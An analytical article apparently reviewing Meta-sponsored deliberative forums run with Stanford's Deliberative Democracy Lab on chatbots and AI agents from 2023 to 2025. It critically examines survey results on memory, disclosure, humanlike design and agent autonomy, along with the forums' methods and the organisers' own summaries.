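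The Finnish trial can't show which part of a forum changes people's minds, since all three versions included the briefing, the discussion and the experts. But it suggests that software can replace the human chair with little loss, at least on subjects like petrol prices that people already know something about.

The platform randomly skips about 15% of the nudges it would otherwise send to silent individuals, so researchers can compare people who received a nudge with similar people who did not. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for English-language rooms from July 2022 to March 2024, including some from Meta's metaverse forum. Within 30 seconds, 10.4% of those who received a nudge asked to speak, compared with 6.4% of those whose nudge the platform skipped.

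That is a 65% relative increase, but about nine in ten people still didn't respond to a nudge. A person's first nudge works about 15% of the time, and the effect disappears by the fourth.

The same researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to rate contributions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as whether the speaker gave examples and whether the ideas were new. Contributions after a nudge scored about the same as those after a skipped nudge. The ratings seem usable for averages. When eight research assistants rated 30 of the same statements, GPT-4's ratings were closer to the group's average than individual assistants' ratings were, though the average of any three assistants was closer still.

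Meta's forum scored lower on these ratings. Participants in its North American and British rooms gave fewer examples and introduced fewer new ideas than participants in a 2021 American forum on climate change and voting systems. Meta's participants may have had less experience to draw on, since most people have voted or watched others vote but few have spent much time in virtual reality. If so, discussions about AI agents may have the same problem.

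### Whether the discussion itself changes opinions

Everyone at a forum gets the same briefing and can watch the same experts, but each room has a different conversation. If opinions change differently from room to room, the conversations are the likely reason.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (*Beyond Polarization*, 2026) used this idea to study the 2021 forum, which Stanford held with 38 American colleges. They had language models rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups. One rating recorded whether the speaker opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2). They compared each group's average rating with the change in its participants' opinions, adjusting for their initial opinions.

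In rooms where statements averaged half a step more supportive, participants' final opinions averaged about 0.8 points more favourable on the 0 to 10 scale. Participants might have argued for views they had already formed from the briefing, so Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis for those who had made no statement on the topic, on average 28% of a room. Their opinions were also more favourable, by about 0.6 points for the same half step. Because the software had assigned people to rooms more or less at random, this is hard to explain unless the silent members were influenced by what they heard.

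This finding suggests that a company that skipped the discussion and only sent out the briefing would not get quite the same results, because the discussion seems to have an effect of its own. The finding is also direct evidence that people in the same room influence one another, which the significance tests for the 2023 forum did not account for.

Goyal and colleagues found that the link between talk and opinion was stronger when speakers justified their views, but not when they introduced new ideas. They conclude that participants selectively take up well-reasoned arguments. This conclusion may be too generous, because the justification rating measured whether a statement contained "examples or anecdotes". A vivid personal story would score well, and people may find it persuasive whether or not it is a good reason.

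They could not do the same analysis for Meta's forums because the transcripts and the survey questions did not match cleanly. Instead they used a statistic called Kendall's tau to study how participants' opinions moved relative to one another. For each proposal, they compared every pair of participants to see whether the one who was more favourable in the first survey was still more favourable in the second. Tau is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped.

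In the 2023 forum, the median tau was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, which means that about 34% of pairs swapped places among participants and 31% among controls. Participants had the lower tau on 41 of 44 questions. Goyal and colleagues, who state that assignment to the two groups was random, interpret the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their positions. The effect is very consistent across questions, but small compared with the reordering in the control group. A slanted briefing would also cause reordering if it persuaded the more persuadable participants and left the rest unmoved.

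### What participants thought of the process and what they learned

Participants rated the 2023 forum 8 out of 10 or higher in every country, according to Chang and colleagues. After the forum on AI glasses, 87% of the Americans and 93.3% of the Indians called the event valuable. More than 90% in each country agreed that the platform had given everyone the opportunity to take part.

Not everyone used the opportunity to speak, and 28% of participants made no statement on a typical topic in 2021. These ratings also leave out people who dropped out before the final survey, who probably enjoyed the event less.

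A fifth of the Americans agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". In India, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that 50.9% agreed. Some of that gap may exist because the Indian participants were more inclined to agree with any survey statement. Majorities of them said, for example, that individuals, companies and governments should each decide how people use AI glasses in public. But their answer may also be accurate, since the platform asks people to respond to neglected arguments, and someone who has just argued the opposite could reasonably feel pushed. Asking the same question in groups with human moderators would show whether 20% or 50% is unusual.

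The lab also tested participants' knowledge before and after the glasses forum, with multiple-choice questions.

| Share answering correctly | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% | 35.2% | 33.4% |
| What a language model's "hallucinations" are | 38.4% | 55.0% | 39.0% | 47.9% |
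| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% | 38.4% | 42.3% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% | 16.6% | 15.8% |

Participants learned vocabulary, but much less about how the systems work and almost nothing about the data that language models use. After a forum about AI wearables, the Indian participants were no better at saying what these devices are.

The lab acknowledges that the forum clarified definitions more than it improved understanding of how AI works. This matters for the claim that a Deliberative Poll reveals informed opinion. People can sensibly judge whether glasses should record strangers without knowing how a model learns, but their views on sharing personal data with an AI company are harder to call informed if they don't know what such companies use data for.

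### Warmer views of AI

The lab has also asked participants whether AI has a positive impact on their everyday life, work and personal life, and combined the answers into one measure. The share who thought so rose in every sample for which the lab gives figures.

| Country | Forum | Change in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Chatbots, 2023 | +4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | Chatbots, 2023 | +4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
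| India | Agents, 2024 | +11.7 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| India | Glasses, 2025 | +4.6 | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Nigeria | Agents, 2024 | +11.5 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | Agents, 2024 | +8.4 | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| South Africa | Agents, 2024 | +1.1 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Spain | Chatbots, 2023 | +8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Turkey | Agents, 2024 | +11.8 | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| United States | Chatbots, 2023 | +4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
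| United States | Glasses, 2025 | +9.0 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The American figures started much lower in 2025 than in 2023. Even after their forum, the 2025 participants were less positive than the 2023 participants had been before theirs. American opinion may well have cooled in those two years, but the forums recruited different people for different subjects, so part of the gap could come from the samples. (The lab writes that the American figure after deliberation fell by 9.7 points between the two forums. Its own table shows a fall from 54.4% to 47.2%, which is 7.2 points. It also attributes the 2025 figure in one place to the Industry-Wide Forum, though the table belongs to the forum on glasses.)

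The share with a positive view of AI rose in all eleven cases, which is unlikely to be chance. It is less clear whether the forums won over people who had been negative about AI. The table shows only the positive share, which also rises when people who had answered "don't know" form a positive opinion. On whether glasses should record without being told to, for instance, the share of American participants answering "don't know" fell from 13.3% to 3.9%. A similar fall on the general question could have raised the positive share by several points without any critics changing their minds. The table also leaves out the control group, so it doesn't show how much of the rise would have happened without the forums.

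### Learning or persuasion

The organisers attribute these changes to learning. A sceptic could say that participants were persuaded to like AI better, since a company that sells AI products paid for the weekend and helped to develop the briefing.

Some critics of deliberative forums in general would find this unsurprising. Bacchi (2024), in *Citizens assemblies and WPR*, argues that any recommendations will reflect how the organisers framed the problem. Her criticism applies here because a group that spends an hour on whether chatbots should remember conversations has already accepted that there will be chatbots, and may come away feeling that the remaining problems are manageable.

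Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, calls such events "consensus machines" that turn disagreement into something the authorities can manage. This description fits Meta's forums less well, because participants don't have to agree, and in the metaverse forum Goyal and colleagues found that opinions grew further apart on 28 of 71 questions. In 2023, participants' opinions moved closer together on 40 of 44 questions, but the control group's opinions also did so on 43 of 44.

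The more specific results from 2023 look more like learning than advertising, because a company selling chatbots would be unlikely to choose the messages that gained most agreement. Among the statements about AI that participants assessed, agreement across the four countries rose most for the statement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. It rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In Germany, the biggest gain was for a statement about privacy and data security.

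Other changes suited the sponsor better. Participants in all four countries became less worried that chatbots would make students worse at critical thinking, though by only 0.7 points in the United States. In Spain, agreement that chatbots will make people feel less lonely rose by 10.6 points. A briefing could not have settled either question in 2023, so it is hard to call these changes gains in knowledge.

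*DeliberationBench* offers some evidence that does not depend on Meta's briefing. The researchers had people discuss questions from a Meta Community Forum with a language model instead of attending a forum. Across the questions, their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of forum participants, while people who talked to the model about something unrelated showed no such pattern. The arguments that moved people at the forum were therefore probably not unique to the sponsor's materials. But a language model is also an AI company's product, so it isn't an ideal neutral source on how the public should feel about AI.

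Learning is the better explanation for the changes in participants' views on specific policies. It is a weaker explanation for why they became more positive about AI in general, because they learned so little about how AI works. Trying a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys may also have contributed.

The lab could start by using its existing data to check whether the people who learned the most also warmed the most to AI. A second survey six months later would show whether those warmer views lasted beyond the weekend.

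In a Norwegian experiment, as Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong describe it, Arnesen and colleagues had two groups deliberate on different topics and used each as the comparison for the other. This design could help separate the effect of discussing a topic from the effect of attending the event. For example, Meta could sponsor a forum in which half the participants discuss AI and the other half discuss public transport. If both halves came away liking AI more, the cause would be the event or gratitude to its sponsor, because only one half would have heard arguments about AI.

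The most informative test would give half the rooms the usual briefing and the other half one drafted by an organisation critical of the sponsor, with the same proposals and experts. If opinions moved the same way in both halves, the sponsor's emphasis would be unlikely to have caused the change. If they moved in opposite directions, Meta's role in developing the briefing would cast serious doubt on the results. The platform already runs dozens of rooms at once and lets organisers give them different agendas, so most of the extra work would be writing the second briefing.

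## What four countries said about chatbots in 2023

By the end of the weekend in October 2023, majorities in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States were willing to let a chatbot remember past conversations and act as humanlike as possible if the user knew about it. No more than 38% in any country favoured letting a chatbot do so without telling the user.

Participants gave these answers early in the history of chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's event page, *What principles should guide generative AI’s engagement with users?*, introduced generative AI as "a relatively new type of AI". Most participants had tried ChatGPT or something like it, but most spent less than an hour a day on such tools. Over the following year, according to CDDRL, generative AI moved beyond text to images, video and audio, and from chatbots to agents. *DeliberationBench*, which reuses 34 of the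 forum's questions, expects that many of them will soon need newer polls. The 2023 figures may be a poor guide to opinion now.

The tables below give the percentage in favour before and after deliberation, as Chang and colleagues report it. Some of the rises partly reflect fewer "don't know" answers. A dagger (†) means the change in participants' average rating differed significantly from the change in the control group's. The five German effects that regression to the mean could explain have no dagger, and chance probably accounts for a few of the marked effects.

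### Personal data

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even without telling the user | 42 → 30† | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38† | 44 → 34† |
| Use past conversations if the user knows | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84† | 67 → 75 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can see and delete them | 77 → 83† | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88† | 67 → 78† |
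| Use other data, such as the user's online activity | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| Use such data with the user's permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |
| Prioritise standard responses that do not rely on user data | 51 → 61† | 49 → 57 | 53 → 57 | 59 → 65 |

Notifying users increased support for chatbots using past conversations far more than letting users delete them did. After deliberation, 25% to 38% of participants favoured this use without notice, and 74% to 84% favoured it with notice. Adding the right to see and delete the history raised support by only another 3 to 7 points, to between 78% and 88%.

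The notice could be minimal. According to the wording reproduced in *DeliberationBench*, the survey defined informing users as "somehow reminding or notifying them" that the chatbot's makers had designed it in a particular way. Users did not have to agree to anything. Most of the proposals were about notice, although Chang and colleagues often describe the results as support for "user consent". Among the data proposals, only the one on online activity mentioned permission.

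The discussions made participants less willing to accept secret use of past conversations and, in most countries, more willing to accept use that the user could control. The American result on deletion is weaker than its dagger suggests, because participants started below the controls (6.98 against 7.49) and both groups finished at 7.50. The gap between the groups also closed or narrowed on two other American effects, those on scientific sources and on reminders that the user is talking to a bot. The fourth American effect, a fall in support for using conversations without notice, does not have this problem.

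Meta's summary overstated the changes. Broxmeyer wrote that agreement with using past conversations, as long as people know, "rose as a result of the deliberations". That is true of Spain. In the United States the share in favour rose, but the average rating went up by 0.09 points among both participants and controls. In Brazil and Germany support fell slightly. Broxmeyer also wrote that perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That figure matches the rise in the share of Germans who knew what a chatbot "hallucination" is. The largest rise in any country's support for a proposal was 16 points. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in 2026, describes an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as people know, which is closer to the data because about three quarters or more were in favour in every country.

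Germany and Brazil disagreed sharply about whether chatbots should use people's online activity. With no conditions attached, 65% of Brazilians would allow it, compared with 32% of Germans. Support was higher in both countries if the chatbot had to ask permission, but the gap was still 25 points. The two countries were within four points of each other on letting chatbots use past conversations if users were told. Germans therefore don't seem to have objected to personalisation itself, but apparently distinguished between what people tell a chatbot and what they do elsewhere online. The forum didn't significantly change support for either online-activity proposal in any country, so the disagreement predated it.

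The wording also affected the answers. In Brazil, 65% accepted the use of online activity but only 30% accepted the use of past conversations without notice, which is odd because browsing records are arguably more intrusive. The proposal on online activity didn't mention whether users would know, while the one on conversations stated that they might not. Drawing attention to secrecy probably lowered support. The 40 to 50 points that notice added to support for using past conversations are therefore measured against a proposal that was explicit about secrecy. A proposal that didn't mention whether users would know would probably have received a level of support somewhere in between.

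### Reminders that the user is talking to a bot

Participants also chose how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot. No option won a majority in any country.

| When the chatbot should say so | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Periodically, such as every few questions | 19 → 22 | 27 → 35 | 29 → 43 | 27 → 37 |
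| When the user first registers | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |
| Never, because users should assume it | 12 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 3 |

After deliberation, telling users once, at registration, was the most popular single option in all four countries. But participants who wanted more than that were split between two options, which together drew between 47% and 56% support, depending on the country. In the United States, most participants wanted repeated reminders. The result is therefore weak evidence of a mandate for a single notice.

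The total share wanting repeated reminders changed by only a few points in each country. Support for a reminder with every reply fell sharply in every country except Brazil, and most of those who stopped supporting it seem to have switched to a less frequent reminder. Participants had presumably begun to imagine using such a chatbot.

Chang and colleagues found that this movement was larger than the control group's in Spain and the United States. The averages they report, about 2.2 to 2.6, are probably based on the four answer options, numbered from 1 (every reply) to 4 (never). They present the averages as scores on a scale from 0 to 10, which would suggest that participants strongly opposed disclosure.

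### Humanlike design, emotions and romance

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even without telling the user | 27 → 24† | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62† | 47 → 52 |
| Use the user's emotional cues, only if the user knows | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76† | 58 → 69† | 55 → 61 |
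| Draw out the user's deepest thoughts and feelings, only if the user knows | 64 → 71 | 56 → 56 | 58 → 66 | 57 → 56 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, without romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Allow any use, including romance, if the user knows | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Allow any legal use, whether or not the user knows | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |
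| Allow help with human relationships without the other person knowing | 35 → 29† | 21 → 18 | 16 → 19 | 26 → 26 |
| Allow such help only if the other person knows | 56 → 57 | 65 → 62 | 53 → 54 | 51 → 52 |

Notice again made a large difference to views on humanlike design, though the American majority of 52% is too small to rely on. Even a truly random sample of 393 people would have a margin of error of about five points, so the true figure could easily be below half.

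The organisers also asked participants to place themselves on a scale from never making chatbots humanlike to making them as humanlike as possible. In Spain, the share on the humanlike side rose from 37.7% to 53.7%, the biggest rise of the forum. This is a net change of 16 points. Chang and colleagues describe it as 16% of the Spanish participants changing their minds, but many more may have moved in each direction. Goyal and colleagues found a good deal of such two-way movement across the forum as a whole. Chang and colleagues do not compare answers to this question with the control group's, but Spanish participants' support for humanlike design with notice rose more than the control group's.

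German participants were 20 points more favourable to a chatbot that responds to emotional cues than to one that tries to draw out a user's deepest feelings. The gap was only five points among Americans, and Brazilians slightly preferred the second. The stated purpose in both proposals was to offer "the greatest potential support", and neither proposal had a version without notice, so participants may have been approving the promised support as much as the notice.

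Unlike with other uses, participants were not won over to romantic chatbots by the condition that users know they are talking to a chatbot. In the discussion that Democracy Technologies observed, the first speaker had no problem with romantic use if users knew, and cited the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another participant called the idea creepy, but added that it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. In the final survey, about 37% in every country favoured letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance, as long as they know it is a chatbot, while 43% to 51% were opposed. Support in Germany rose by 11 points, but German participants still rated the proposal lower afterwards than the control group did (4.31 against 4.76).

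More people supported allowing any legal use "regardless of whether they are informed", even though that proposal's wording offered less protection. This was probably because it mentioned the law and did not spell out uses such as romance.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) analysed a sample of the discussions and reported that participants in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against romance with chatbots. But in the survey after deliberation, 47% of Spaniards and 46% of Brazilians opposed allowing it, compared with 51% of Germans. Some people in the sampled discussions may have spoken forcefully, but the survey is the better guide to how many agreed with them.

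Participants thought that when someone uses a chatbot to help with a relationship, the other person should know. In Brazil, support for doing so secretly fell among participants but rose slightly in the control group, so the forum probably made participants there warier of secret use.

### Sources and perspectives

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65† |
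| Rely primarily on globally recognised authorities | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 |
| Rely primarily on the user's national organisations | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51 | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 |
| Give international organisations' perspectives, even if they conflict with local ones | 70 → 62† | 65 → 63 | 47 → 55† | 52 → 55 |
| Give national organisations' perspectives, whatever their human rights record | 54 → 44 | 28 → 30 | 35 → 34 | 35 → 39 |
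| Give national organisations' perspectives, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 53 → 61 | 58 → 70 | 60 → 68† | 51 → 62 |

Participants cared less about whether a perspective was national or international than about whether it respected human rights. The human rights condition raised support for national organisations' perspectives by 40 points in Germany and 18 in Brazil. For local organisations' perspectives, it raised support by 41 points in Germany and 11 in Brazil.

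Support for international perspectives that conflict with local ones fell in Brazil and rose in Spain, and both changes differed significantly from the control group's. This is unusually good evidence that a forum can make opinion in two countries diverge. The fall in Brazil is consistent with BIT's finding that Brazilians stood out in the discussions for insisting on local perspectives. Some participants in other countries suggested a compromise, with international sources for widely accepted matters such as human rights and local ones for nuance.

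But 77% of Brazilians also wanted chatbots to present a topic's tradeoffs "from the country in which they were created". Many of the best-known chatbots come from the United States, so taken literally, this would give Brazilian users an American perspective. The wording is confusing, and some participants may have thought "they" meant the tradeoffs, so it would be unwise to base a policy on that answer.

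### Predictable, offensive and single-purpose chatbots

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for information should prefer predictable responses | 71 → 76 | 63 → 75† | 70 → 75 | 71 → 76 |
| Chatbots for amusement should prefer unpredictable, edgy responses | 52 → 49 | 42 → 48 | 49 → 56† | 44 → 49 |
| Users should control how predictable a chatbot is | 68 → 69 | 59 → 70 | 66 → 72 | 67 → 75 |
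| Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66 → 73 | 61 → 66 | 68 → 66 | 63 → 67 |
| An entertaining character may say offensive things | 52 → 46 | 38 → 45 | 43 → 49 | 45 → 53 |
| An assistant may say offensive things | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
| Any chatbot may say offensive things if the user knows | 56 → 50† | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |
| A task-based chatbot should not answer questions outside its task | 50 → 52 | 53 → 59 | 52 → 62† | 61 → 68 |
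| An entertaining chatbot should not answer questions outside that role | 42 → 48 | 41 → 49 | 41 → 56† | 43 → 58 |

The countries agreed most about chatbots meant to inform people, and about three quarters of participants in each wanted these to give predictable answers. Opinion was split over edgy chatbots meant to amuse. Most participants wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default and to let users change how predictable they are.

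Warning users about offensive content did little to make it acceptable to participants. Brazil was the only country where a majority initially supported allowing it with a warning, and that support fell during the forum. Warnings may help less with offensive content than with memory because a warning does not remove the insult, while users who know that a chatbot remembers what they type can at least be careful.

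The last two proposals are the most outdated because they depend on a chatbot having a single purpose, such as telling jokes or completing a particular task. People now use the same assistant for almost everything.

### What a condition can and cannot show

In Germany, 74% of participants favoured chatbots using past conversations with notice, and 25% favoured it without notice. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, about half of all participants supported the practice only with notice. They objected to the secrecy, so a company that dropped memory altogether would remove a feature they supported when notice was given.

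These pairs do not show how much people would give up to get the condition, because participants who supported notice did not have to pay for it, put up with interruptions or accept a worse chatbot. Almost anyone would choose to know if they gave up nothing for it. The question about reminders came closer to presenting a trade-off, because a message with every reply is tedious, and support for the most thorough option fell to 6% in Spain.

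Because participants rated each option separately, they could also favour two that conflict, such as a chatbot drawing "primarily" on global authorities and "primarily" on national organisations. In Brazil, 77% favoured the first and 69% the second. These add up to 146%, so at least 46% of participants must have favoured both. The minimum overlap was 44% in Spain, 35% in Germany and 24% in the United States.

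Majorities in all four countries also supported both personalisation with permission and standard responses that do not rely on user data. These answers are easier to reconcile, since a chatbot could give standard responses until the user agrees to personalisation, which is roughly how Chang and colleagues interpret the results. But participants never had to choose between the two.

Participants did have to choose on one issue, help with human relationships. The organisers asked them to place themselves on a scale from allowing it even if the other person doesn't know about it to allowing it only if that person knows.

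| Position on the scale | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the other person does not know | 19 → 19 | 10 → 14 | 16 → 11 | 16 → 20 |
| Only if the other person knows | 58 → 65 | 72 → 70 | 67 → 71 | 63 → 63 |

Between 63% and 71% ended up on the disclosure side of the scale, more than had favoured disclosed help when rating it by itself. Some people who disliked the whole idea probably chose disclosure as the less bad option. Companies would have learned more from a similar scale for memory, with more useful answers at one end and less stored data at the other, than from another proposal that most people could easily support.

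### Differences between and within countries

Some of the gap between Brazil and Germany could reflect differences in how people use a rating scale. Brazilians gave high ratings to many proposals, including some that conflict with each other. But only 30% accepted the use of past conversations without notice, so they were not agreeing with everything. They were also younger, averaging 39 years old against 52 in Germany. Age may explain part of the 33-point gap on online activity, but probably not all of it.

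Views on using chatbots for romance barely differed between countries but varied greatly by age. Before the forum, Americans under 45 were about 20 to 40 percentage points more favourable than older Americans to letting people use chatbots for romance, for any legal purpose or for help with human relationships. These gaps shrank slightly afterwards. American men were also about 20 points more favourable than women to allowing romantic use. In Germany, men and women differed most over offensive content, which about 60% of men and 35% of women would allow. Company rules that varied only by country would not account for these differences by age and sex.

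Brazilians aged 18 to 24 changed their minds the most about chatbots using past conversations. Their support for allowing this without notice fell by about 30 points, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the group had only around 50 people.

American users and non-users differed on humanlike design as well as on romance. Users were about 20 points more favourable to such design in the United States and about 15 points more favourable in Spain. In Brazil and Germany, users and non-users mostly agreed.

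Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, which announced the results, says that users and non-users "began to bridge their differences". This is broadly right, with exceptions. In Spain, the gap on offensive content widened. In Brazil, the gap on allowing such content with notice widened, largely because non-users withdrew their support. Spain's gap on past conversations narrowed mainly because non-users came round to the users' view, rather than because the two groups compromised. Each country had only about 130 to 160 non-users, and Chang and colleagues do not compare these non-users' changes with those of non-users in the control group.

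The people who used chatbots in 2023 had chosen to try a new product early, so their views may differ from those of the public once chatbots became common. People who took up chatbots later, perhaps because an employer or a school expected it, may be less forgiving.

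## What the 2024 and 2025 forums said about AI agents

Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which a user can ignore, an AI agent's misunderstanding may already have led it to book the wrong flight. The 2024 and 2025 forums therefore discussed how much initiative an agent should take, when it must stop and ask, and which tasks it may finish alone. These questions hardly arose with chatbots. The organisers also returned to the topic of memory, because an agent needs to know a lot about a person to act for them.

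In October 2024, participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals, according to CDDRL. That was half as many as in 2023, so they had roughly twice as long for each. Large majorities had used some kind of AI, but Chang and colleagues wrote in their report on the 2024 forum that users had only "begun to explore" agents.

Four abstracts in a conference programme of the World Association for Public Opinion Research describe the results by country. Serban's abstract covers India. Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* covers Nigeria and South Africa; it does not name the forum, but the countries and proposals match the forum's. Yadav's *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* and Hernandez Marquez's *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* describe the results without figures.

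| Country | Memory and personalisation | Emotional cues and human relationships |
|---|---|---|
| India | Support for letting users choose and update what an agent remembers rose by 17.9%, the largest rise | More caution about humanlike interaction and relationships than about personalisation |
| Nigeria | 82.8% favoured memory by default and 90.9% favoured memory that users set | 88.5% favoured responses to emotional cues if the user knows |
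| Saudi Arabia | Support for tailoring answers to region and culture rose | Support for secret help with relationships fell |
| South Africa | 58.1% favoured memory by default | Less support than in Nigeria for responses to emotional cues |
| Turkey | Participants preferred culturally tailored answers to standardised ones | Support for secret help with relationships fell slightly |

None of the abstracts compares these changes with the control group's, and the samples were small, averaging 177 people per country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points.

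### What an agent may remember

Participants considered whether an agent should remember a user's past behaviour and preferences by default, ask for permission once, or let the user choose what to store and change that choice later. CDDRL reports that participants preferred the options in which the user makes an active choice.

In Nigeria, 82.8% favoured memory by default and 90.9% favoured memory that users set, so at least 73.7% must have favoured both. For most Nigerians, then, user control improved a feature they would have accepted anyway. Support for the default was about 25 points lower in South Africa, a gap too large to put down to chance.

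According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants supported agents remembering prior conversations, "especially if" transparency and user controls are in place. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, published by Meta, the forum's sponsor, uses "as long as" instead, which makes the controls a condition and is therefore stricter for Meta. The Nigerian and South African figures fit the lab's wording better, because majorities in both countries accepted memory without the user choosing it first.

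A product team could meet the participants' preference to "select and update" the agent's memory either by leaving memory off until the user chooses what to keep, or by turning everything on and providing a settings page. Many people never open a settings page, so in practice the second design is close to memory by default. The result favours the first design only if participants meant that the agent should wait for their choice, as CDDRL's description of "active choices" suggests.

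Participants also wanted agents to teach users about personalisation and data use. Tsoi reports support above 80% in both African countries for two such proposals, and 92.9% in Nigeria for real-time education on how an agent uses data. People would probably not enjoy this education as much as they approved of it. Explaining data use every time an agent checks a calendar would be at least as tiresome as the reminders with every reply, which lost support in 2023.

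### Questions and unrequested suggestions

An agent can take the initiative by asking about a task the user has set, such as which of two Fridays to book, or by raising something the user never mentioned, such as a cheaper phone contract. Participants wanted the first kind of initiative. CDDRL reports that they preferred agents to ask clarifying questions before producing an output, and Meta describes support for "proactive prompting with clarifying questions".

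The evidence on unrequested suggestions is thinner. Serban found that support for agents "nudging" users grew significantly in India. Across the forum, according to CDDRL, participants became less inclined to agree that more proactive agents are intrusive. But none of these summaries distinguishes suggestions that serve the user from those that serve someone trying to sell the user something. People who welcome a reminder that their passport is about to expire may feel differently about a promotion for a sponsor's hotel.

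After deliberating, participants also agreed more that agents save companies time and resources and help people become more creative. But they became less convinced that people will feel less lonely with AI, a belief that had gained support in Spain in 2023.

It is unclear whether men and women wanted agents to take the same degree of initiative. CDDRL writes that gender was "neither a significant nor consistent determinant" of how participants rated the proposals. Hernandez Marquez, who also co-authored the lab's report on the forum, found that Turkish men were consistently more favourable than Turkish women to agents that remember past behaviour and prompt users proactively. Yadav found a similar pattern in Saudi Arabia, but Serban found no such pattern in India.

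These accounts could all be right. With about 90 men and 90 women in a country, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance, so a real difference might fail a significance test. A difference found in only two countries would also not be "consistent" across five. A company launching an agent in Turkey should still assume that women there may want it to be less forward, and test this with a larger sample.

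### Emotional cues and relationships

The lab's release on the 2024 forum lists as a main finding that participants favoured "human-like AI agents that can respond to emotional cues". Meta's summary of the forum omits this finding. An agent of this kind might reply more gently to a user whose messages suggest they are upset. Support varied by country, and was high in Nigeria when the user is informed but lower in South Africa. Serban describes the Indian participants as cautious about humanlike interaction.

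An agent can detect an emotion without pretending to have one. For example, a booking agent can recognise frustration and offer to start again without being humanlike in any other way. CDDRL's account groups detecting emotions with acting humanlike, and reports that participants wanted to know when an agent was doing either. Before deliberating, Indian participants were most excited about using AI to gather information and least excited about using it for social interaction. Together with the fall in the belief that AI relieves loneliness, this suggests that people wanted considerate assistants more than artificial friends, though no published result from the forum tests that directly.

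Participants considered it more acceptable for an agent to help with someone's real-life relationships if the other person knows. The 2023 forum reached the same conclusion about chatbots, but the issue is more pressing with agents because they can do more than suggest how to apologise to a sister. They can also send the apology, read her answer and respond to it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes this as blurring the boundary between an agent acting for people and acting as them.

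The designer of an agent still has to decide which messages need a disclosure. A user's sister would probably want to know that an agent wrote an apology to her, but might not care that it proposed a time for lunch. The fall in support for secret help in Saudi Arabia and Turkey shows only that participants disliked concealment in general, not where they would draw the line between correspondence and scheduling.

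### Which tasks an agent may do alone

CDDRL reports that participants in 2024 were less comfortable with agents completing tasks if this was not transparent to the user. In India, support for agents acting autonomously without such transparency fell after deliberation. Before the event, Turkish participants generally favoured agents completing tasks alone to save time.

Tsoi's most striking figure is that 92% of Nigerians agreed autonomous agents "will save users' time". Agreeing with that prediction doesn't mean they would let agents act for them. Someone can believe an agent will save time and still not want it to access their bank account.

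At the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, participants in the United States and India discussed more directly which tasks to hand over to agents and on what terms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported agents for repetitive or lower-risk tasks and were cautious about complex, high-risk medical and financial ones. They were more open to agents acting autonomously if there were privacy safeguards and user controls, such as a requirement for final approval. They also consistently prioritized knowing when they were dealing with an agent.

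The lab's announcement describes the same preferences. Neither summary gives percentages or separates the American results from the Indian ones. Meta's page links to a results report by the lab, and the lab invites anyone who wants a "full briefing" to contact Siu. Without percentages, "caution" could mean that 20% of participants would let an agent handle a medical task, or that 55% would and the rest objected strongly, and a company would build different products in those two cases.

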